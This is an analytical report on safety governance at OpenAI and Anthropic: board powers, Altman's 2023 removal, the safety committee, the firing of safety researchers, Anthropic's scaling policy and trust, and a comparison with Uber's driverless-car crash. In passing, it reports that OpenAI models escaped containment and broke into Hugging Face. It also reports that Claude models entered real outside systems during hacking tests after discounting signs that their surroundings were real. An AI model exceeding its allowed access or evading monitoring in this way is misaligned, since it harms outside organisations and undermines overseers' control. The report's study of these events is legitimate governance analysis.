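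On paper, this goes well beyond the Preparedness Framework, because a reviewer who objects no longer has to persuade the chief executive. Research leaders have an interest in continuing a run, but giving them a veto does little harm because they cannot use it to force a run through. The safeguard depends on at least one reviewer being willing to object. The dissenting report should help, because without it, every reviewer would rely on a case written by people who want to proceed.

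It is less clear what happens after a veto. The framework gives Leadership "all final decisions", and if that still applies, Altman could overrule the reviewers, or replace one who kept objecting. The new veto covers training runs, not releases. It could slow releases by delaying training, which would fit the spokesperson's reply, but a safety official could not use it to block the release of a finished model.

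Competition could also weaken these requirements. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described its pauses as costly and called for limits that would apply to all developers. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Leadership would also make that judgement, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

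## OpenAI's board and safety committee since 2023

Sam Altman makes the final decision on OpenAI's releases, but he answers to a board of directors that can dismiss him. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned five days later. OpenAI has since given a small committee of directors the narrower power to stop a particular model. Two state attorneys general made that power a condition of the company's restructuring.

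### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the company that built and sold the models. Two of the six directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Their only public explanation was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" (quoted in Field, *Mira Murati's deposition reveals new details about Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI*).

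More detail came out under oath in the spring of 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, claimed that they had shifted to making money behind his back (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and called him deceptive at times (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

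Toner testified that the board based its decision on documents that Murati and Sutskever had supplied. This detail comes from *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated summary of the trial evidence on automated-website.pages.dev. If the summary is right, the directors learned what they needed to know about the chief executive only because two people who reported to him chose to come forward.

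It is less clear how much the removal had to do with safety. NeuronFeed lists the early test of GPT-4 in India among the board's concerns, and Toner had found that Altman overstated what a safety committee had approved. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the removal for the next board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them what the safety reviewers decided. If they stop believing him, they can no longer supervise safety, even if every product so far has been harmless.

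Altman told the court that his removal was an "incredible betrayal". According to Parameter, he said the board had given him little reason beyond a claim that he had not been transparent with it. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk plans to appeal. The jury ruled on Musk's claims, so its verdict does not settle whether the four directors were right about Altman.

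### Why the board could not make it last

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on who ran the company, but OpenAI needed all of them to keep operating.

More than 750 employees, almost the entire staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The offer made the threat believable because they could leave without losing their pay or their work. They also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Few would pay that for a company whose researchers had left. If the staff had gone, the directors would still have had full legal control of OpenAI, but it could no longer have trained models or tested them for safety.

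Some of those who signed did not trust Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. theslop-news.pages.dev reports that he called signing a "Hail Mary", a desperate attempt to save the company from being "destroyed". After Microsoft's offer, the choice was between Altman under a nonprofit board and Altman at Microsoft without one, and someone who cared mainly about safety could reasonably prefer the first.

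The directors also weakened their own position unnecessarily. They appointed Murati as interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, an outsider. The trial evidence indicates that Murati had been discussing Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting his removal. The board also never showed the staff its evidence. Doing so might have persuaded some employees not to sign, but it would probably have exposed Murati and Sutskever as the board's sources while both still worked there.

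Altman returned, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. McCauley, who resigned that month, had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. He left later that year. The Decoder reported that the committee recommended changes to itself after a 90-day review, and that OpenAI turned it into an oversight body of four directors in September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other three were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

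Kolter has the most relevant technical knowledge of the four. His research covers AI safety and how well models withstand attempts to make them fail, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Nakasone ran the US military's Cyber Command, and that experience is useful for judging models that can hack.

OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could, together with the full board, delay a release until its safety concerns had been addressed. Kolter described a weaker power in a November 2025 interview, saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (Fortune, 2025). Executives can turn down a request, so on that wording the committee would have no veto. The wording is firmer in a legal agreement from the week before the interview, in which OpenAI accepted that the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting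 a release.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI signed that agreement because it wanted to change its structure. It is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both offices, it proposed instead that the nonprofit would control the business, which would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. In October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

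Five of the conditions bear on who can stop a model:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company it oversees.
- It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter and his colleagues could therefore stop a model that had passed every test in the Preparedness Framework and that Altman had accepted.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
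- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director of the nonprofit had to be free of the company's board as well.
- The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes the first four, and the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI includes all five. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had. But the agreements also made those powers harder to remove quietly, and they gave the committee an ally that the 2023 directors lacked, a state that can take OpenAI to court.

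Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, counted the mission-only duty and the power to halt releases as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Altman's removal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it lasted only five days, which supports Weissman's conclusion more than it refutes it.

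The power to halt covers only releases, so it did not cover the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A separate clause may reach further, because it requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security when developing models as well as when deploying them. The memorandum does not explain what counts as an effective right or how the committee would exercise it during a test already running. OpenAI has to send the contract to California's attorney general but does not have to publish it.

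All of the nonprofit's directors except the chair and one other person may also sit on the company's board, including the remaining members of the safety committee. Directors who serve on both must take yearly training on their separate duties to each board. The company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

### What the committee can see

A committee that can halt a release still has to find out that there is a reason to. Its information comes from four places:

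| What it can get | Who provides it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings on safety evaluations for major releases | OpenAI's senior management | Management chooses what to present |
| The company board's papers, and a place for the chair at its meetings | The company | The chair has a right only to what the company's directors receive |
| Staff, models and research, on request | The company, under a support agreement with the nonprofit | The nonprofit must reasonably need them for its mission |
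| Anonymous safety reports from staff, at least quarterly | The internal channel that California's SB 53 requires | They go to the company's officers and directors, and reach the chair through them |

Altman is in charge of nearly everyone who prepares this information. At the Musk trial, Kolter described a safety staff of about 200 people in teams for testing, alignment, investigations and other work, according to a copy of The Verge's coverage on techyes.pages.dev. They work for the company, and neither attorney general required it to give the committee its own staff.

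The clause in the third row may be the most useful. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company has to help without charge. The committee could persuade the board to use it to borrow ten engineers to repeat a disputed test, or to get the on-call records of 27 June. However, the engineers would go back to working for the executives whose test they had checked, and this might affect how hard they looked.

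Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified that it had formally delayed at least one model. Because he was under oath, this is better evidence than a company announcement, but a formal delay does not necessarily mean that the committee overruled anyone. It may have only confirmed a decision by executives that the model needed more work. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, AP attributed the delay to the company's researchers, not to the committee.

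### The dismissal of three safety employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on an effort by several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable for monitors. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases.

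OpenAI at first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the firings to the Hugging Face incident or to contact with METR. On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that it did not specify what the three had done.

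Korbak contradicts part of this. He says OpenAI told him, in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had looked at an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

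On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises on releases) and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they had followed the norms in force at the time, and that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The three asked OpenAI to avoid building models that are harder to monitor, to set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders, and to keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company.

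OpenAI may have had both the "clear policies" it referred to and the unfinished ones the researchers described. A company can have a firm general rule against sharing confidential material but no settled rule about what its contact person may tell an investigator it has invited in. The dated text of each policy and the messages in question would probably settle most of the dispute.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Some of the messages may therefore no longer exist. Many people use this setting for ordinary privacy, but it makes it harder to check the three researchers' claim that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. A company whose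 models can break into other organisations also has good reason to control what information leaves it. If executives should keep records of their safety decisions so that others can trace them, the same standard applies to safety staff who deal with outsiders.

The committee was better placed than any outsider to find out what had happened. It could have asked management for the policies and used the nonprofit's right to help from company staff to interview the people involved. Some directors may also have had first-hand knowledge, because the researchers wrote that Balesni had coordinated his work with board members and top executives. The committee does not appear to have replied in public. It treats its proceedings as confidential, so it may have looked into the matter privately, but current employees can't learn the limits from a private inquiry. Wang warned them that anyone who raises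 concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with some of the questions that the committee could have asked about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers asked for specifics after OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar left out the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring.

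The three describe themselves as doing their jobs, which may leave them with less legal protection than whistleblowers. SB 53 lists the people to whom staff can safely report a danger. The list does not include outside researchers, even those the company has invited in.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because the three fired employees published their side within a week, but they could do so only because they had already lost their jobs.

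### What a board needs besides the right to say no

In 2023, OpenAI's directors could remove the chief executive but had no lesser power that they trusted. Removing a chief executive puts the whole company at risk, so a board will rarely do it, and the staff may well resist. The safety committee's power to halt a release is much easier to use. Few engineers would resign because a model came out three weeks late, and Microsoft could not hire away a company's staff over such a delay. This power is the biggest improvement since 2023, and the improvement would be bigger if the committee also had clear authority to pause a training run or an internal test.

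The committee also needs people who will tell it what executives would rather withhold. Murati and Sutskever did this in 2023, and both have since left the company. OpenAI could let the committee hire a few technical staff with direct access to test logs. It could also require the committee's consent to fire anyone who serves as a contact for outside investigators. Executives would object that this rule lets directors interfere in ordinary personnel matters, and an employee might use it to delay a deserved dismissal. Limiting the rule to a few named posts, and the committee's review to two weeks, would address most of these concerns.

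Employees can undo a board's decision, as they did in 2023, so their support is the most valuable it can have. By the autumn of 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI. If the safety committee halted a dangerous model and explained why, many of them would probably support it. In 2023, the board gave staff only one vague sentence to explain its decision. A committee that keeps its delays secret tells staff even less, and loses a chance to show executives that it is willing to use its power. It could publish how many releases it has delayed, and whether management agreed, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

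The safety committee's members also need to be able to keep their seats after an unpopular decision. The attorneys general protected the committee's powers, but the California memorandum does not stop the rest of the nonprofit's board from replacing its members. Anthropic has approached this problem differently, by letting an outside trust choose some of the company's directors.

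## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, together approve decisions to develop or release models. OpenAI's framework has no close equivalent to the officer's post. The trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors is not closely involved in daily decisions about a model. The officer's post comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that scored highest on governance in SaferAI's comparison. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since.

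### The officer's duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", checks major contracts against the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, deals with reports of breaches, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

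Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a similar list but gave the officer a broader responsibility, which was to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the policy was well designed and that staff followed it. The current officer is responsible only for implementing the policy, so after a disaster that the policy failed to foresee, he could answer that he had followed it. The 2025 officer would have had to explain why the policy failed.

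The older version also required the officer to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. The current version assigns that duty to "we" instead. The board should get fuller information than before, with quarterly updates on every report of a possible breach, but no particular person is responsible for sending them.

Neither version names the officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also chief technology officer, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, whom AI Productivity describes as a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the work across teams. An officer who also has a senior technical job may rely on the new head's recommendations, which would give the head much of the real authority.

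The officer's main decision, made jointly with the chief executive, is whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. Anthropic's experts write the report and colleagues comment on it before the two decide. The policy has no rule for cases where they disagree, but since the report goes to both for approval, presumably either can block it. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can do so, he can end the officer's veto by replacing them.

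### From version 2.2 to version 3.4

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Chief executive and officer decide, and inform the board and the trust before going ahead | Chief executive and officer decide, and inform the board and the trust promptly afterwards; in one case both bodies must approve |
| Reports | On a model, once it is notably more capable than the last one assessed | Every three to six months, on all public models and some internal ones |
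| Outside review | Advice from experts, and a yearly check on procedure | The yearly check, and a review of certain Risk Reports and of any that the trust selects |
| Pausing | Training stops if the required security is missing | Delay is compulsory only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Incident procedures | Promised, with exercises | Absent from the governance commitments |
| Changing the policy | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves after consulting the trust | The same |

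The last row shows who approved the rewrite. Version 2.2 required Amodei and the officer to propose it and the board to approve it. The trust had a right to be consulted but could not have stopped it.

The board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. It is especially easy to abuse because every company can make it about the others, so it makes sense not to leave the final say to the two executives. However, someone first has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties, so the executives may be the ones who decide whether they need approval.

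Anthropic handled a similar problem better elsewhere in the same document. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks so. Applying the same rule to marginal risk would let the trust claim a decision for itself.

The new reports cover more than the old ones did. They must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. However, many decisions will fall between two reports. Anthropic promises a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it allows itself 30 days from that judgement, so staff could be using the model for a month before outsiders read anything about it. The next Risk Report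 must review how the company decided to use the model.

Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have given their approval. A critical review could embarrass them into changing course, but the reviewers have no power to delay anything.

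### The commitment to pause

Version 2.2 contained a rule that could stop a training run without anyone having to persuade others to stop it. If a model needed a higher level of security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train models of equal or greater ability. It would monitor new models during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and pause if one matched the earlier model's ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces this promise back to the first version, from 2023.

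Even then, a footnote to the promise let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's reason for giving up the general promise is that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and commits itself to delay in only two situations:

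- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

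Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close behind and less careful, which is probably Anthropic's situation at the end of 2026. OpenAI has released a model that it rated Critical for hacking, so Anthropic would find it hard to show a clear lead. It would be just as hard to show that every competitor has the risk under control, because OpenAI's models have repeatedly escaped.

Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, which it clarified in April after readers had found the February text unclear. The policy also promises that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This freedom weakens the officer's position, because he now usually has to persuade Amodei, the chief executive, to pause. In 2025 he could tell Amodei that the policy required a pause, and Amodei would have had to comply, break the company's published rule or get the board to change it.

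The collective argument is a good reason not to promise to stop for years while rivals carry on. It is a weaker reason not to promise short pauses to fix a known security fault, since these would set Anthropic back only slightly against its rivals. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause in those cases.

### One named officer: for and against

A single officer makes it easier to trace responsibility. If a model causes a catastrophe, an investigator knows which two people approved the report it depended on, and a board can question them. At Google DeepMind, the investigator would first have to identify "the appropriate governance function". One person can also act faster than a committee when a test is going wrong outside working hours, provided that person has the power to stop it.

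Employees also know where to take concerns, and version 3.4 improves their options. Anonymous reports used to go to the officer. Staff can now also choose an executive who does not report to him, and complaints about the officer must reach at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so they can tell whether the public version omits anything important. This only helps if they expect executives to listen, and some Anthropic employees told Axios in November that they did not trust the company's executives to put safety before profit.

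There is some evidence that the system catches mistakes. In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, which few companies do. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area it had not established the safety margin the policy called for.

How Anthropic resolved those failures also illustrates the main objection. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. Its reasons were plausible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But the officer helps to apply the rules, interprets them where they are unclear and proposes new ones when they prove inconvenient, so a reader cannot easily tell whether a change fixes a real flaw or just suits the company.

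Version 2.2 is another example. It changed only a footnote on security, so that at the level called ASL-3 Anthropic no longer had to defend against employees with standing access to a model. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting hold of an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one would add little to it. The argument may be right, but the relaxed standard took effect only eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

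Kaplan is also chief science officer, which is a further problem because that job gives him a stake in research going well. The European code's standard arrangement keeps the executive who monitors risk out of research for that reason. The conflict is sharpest over automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, at the core of its business plan. Under the company's scaling policy, the same achievement is a danger threshold, so someone in both posts would be trying to reach that threshold while also judging whether the company had reached it.

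Combining the jobs gives the officer knowledge and status but takes away independence, which is the trade-off Thompson described. An officer from outside research might not understand the evidence, and researchers might ignore one who lacked standing among them. A co-founder is also harder to push aside than a hired compliance manager.

How much that drawback matters depends on the purpose of the second signature. As an invented example, suppose a chief executive and an officer would each overlook a serious flaw in a risk assessment 20% of the time. If they judge independently, both overlook it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the officer always defers to the chief executive, the figure is 20%, the same as with no officer. If the officer defers half the time and judges independently otherwise, it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%. Two people who founded a company together and read the same report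 are unlikely to judge almost independently.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be another source of independence. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements designed to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the directors.

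That power grew in stages, tied to dates and to the amount of money the company had raised. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust Anthropic's main innovation on the public benefit corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh its mission against shareholders' profits, but shareholders ordinarily choose the directors and can replace those who give the mission too much weight. At Anthropic, the trustees choose some of the directors instead.

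Electing directors is a slow and indirect way to influence a decision about a model. The trustees can't halt a training run or a release, whereas OpenAI's safety committee, which has a narrower role in the company, can stop a particular release. Nor do the trustees approve Risk Reports, except where marginal risk is important. If they thought a model too dangerous, they could ask the directors to intervene, and eventually replace the ones they elect. A board that wanted to overrule Amodei would then face the same difficulty OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

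Amendments in April 2026 gave the trust some smaller powers that it is much more likely to use. Outside reviewers now need the trust's approval, and the trust must receive regular briefings and can demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report. That last power is particularly useful to trustees who aren't AI specialists. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his background in law, governance and international affairs in a statement released by Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. If so, its members will need their own experts to tell them whether a Risk Report is convincing.

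Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called these provisions a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. They protect the company from foolish or captured trustees, but they also let shareholders with enough votes remove trustees' powers for being too cautious.

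Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale, set out a new distribution of votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which investors can buy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while the trust elects most of the board.

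Outside investors thus have little say, which should shield safety decisions from shareholders who want faster returns. The founders gain most from the arrangement. Mowshowitz concludes that they can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. On this reading, Anthropic's employees could defeat the trustees by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023.

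The two people who approve Risk Reports, Amodei and Kaplan, probably belong to the group of seven that could help to weaken the body checking them. Both are co-founders, and *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that the group leaves out only one co-founder, Mann.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) finds that the filing leaves the company room to depart from that promise, and expects pressure for profits to test it. The founders' votes would let them resist that pressure but don't oblige them to.

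### Who decided that the research threshold had been reached

An early test of the officer's power to interpret the policy came two weeks after the filing. The policy's threshold for automated research is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The second condition requires two years of progress in one year, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if models normally gained a factor of 9 a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, they would have to gain a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

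Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to apply. The July version clarifies that a steady overall pace of progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold in its policy. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before the filing had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's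 newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but they may have different consequences. An outside review is compulsory only if a *model* is highly capable or the trust asks for one. Anthropic could say that it has passed the threshold as a company, but that none of its present models has and so no review is due yet. Whether that reading is acceptable is a judgement call about the policy, so the decision belongs to the officer. The sentence Zinner quotes attributes the determination to the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officer made it.

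METR's review shows that outsiders can disagree with Anthropic in public. METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's judgement came months after the models it concerned, too late to affect the original decisions about them.

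### A delayed training run and four misconfigured tests

Anthropic says it delayed pretraining a recent model for security work. Under version 2.2, missing security measures could have made such a delay compulsory. Under the current policy, such a delay is mostly voluntary, so this one is a sign that the company will sometimes accept a burden its rules do not impose.

The delay is weaker evidence about the officer because, like OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, it could have happened with or without a veto. It would help to know who asked for the delay, whether research leaders opposed it, and whether the officer would have won if Amodei had sided with them.

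The other test went badly. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting signs that their surroundings were real.

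That finding is about the models, but responsibility for the misconfiguration lay with whoever set up the test environment and whoever should have checked it. The policy assigns neither job. The officer is responsible for implementing the policy as a whole, but someone who reads a Risk Report every few months can't realistically check a network connection. The European code's standard arrangement would make the executive who runs the tests and a manager under her responsible for the risk.

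Anthropic itself reported these four cases, and UK government testers reported a separate one. A company deserves some credit for finding and publishing its own failures, but responsibility depends mainly on who first saw that a test had reached a real system and whether that person could stop the test.

On that second point the policy has become weaker. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised procedures for emergencies, including pausing training, and exercises to practise them. The governance commitments in version 3.4 include neither. The officer can approve or refuse "development" decisions, and a test in progress may count as development. But an engineer on duty at night needs to know whether it does without consulting the officer. Anthropic may keep emergency procedures in another document, since it deals with some legal requirements separately.

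The incidents have not changed anyone's responsibilities under the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, three weeks before the first disclosure, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. If Anthropic has assigned a new owner for test environments or a new right to stop a test, it has done so in rules outside the policy.

Anthropic's next Risk Report should explain how the isolation of its training runs and tests failed. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed that isolation among the company's protections, and the policy requires each new report to discuss noteworthy cases in which protections departed from the previous description, even temporarily. Reports are due every three to six months, so Anthropic has until February 2027 to publish the next one. It could also name the post that is now responsible for the isolation.

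## Uber's and Cruise's driverless-car accidents

Driverless-car companies, like AI companies, test unfinished systems that can hurt people outside the company. After serious accidents involving Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023, investigators examined both what the car did and how the company had made its decisions. They published far more about those decisions than anyone has published about the decisions behind the AI incidents of 2026.

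### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, sat in the driver's seat. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

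Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, the system tracked her as a new object, without her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The system was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could only reduce the force of a crash and not prevent it. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

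### Uber's decisions before the crash

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal plan setting out who assessed risk. The head of operations also had a safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management. Nobody independent of the test programme checked that person's safety work.

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Volvo agreed that the systems were incompatible and had given Uber a way to switch off the factory-fitted braking.

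Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber resolved the technical conflict within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking commands should take priority.

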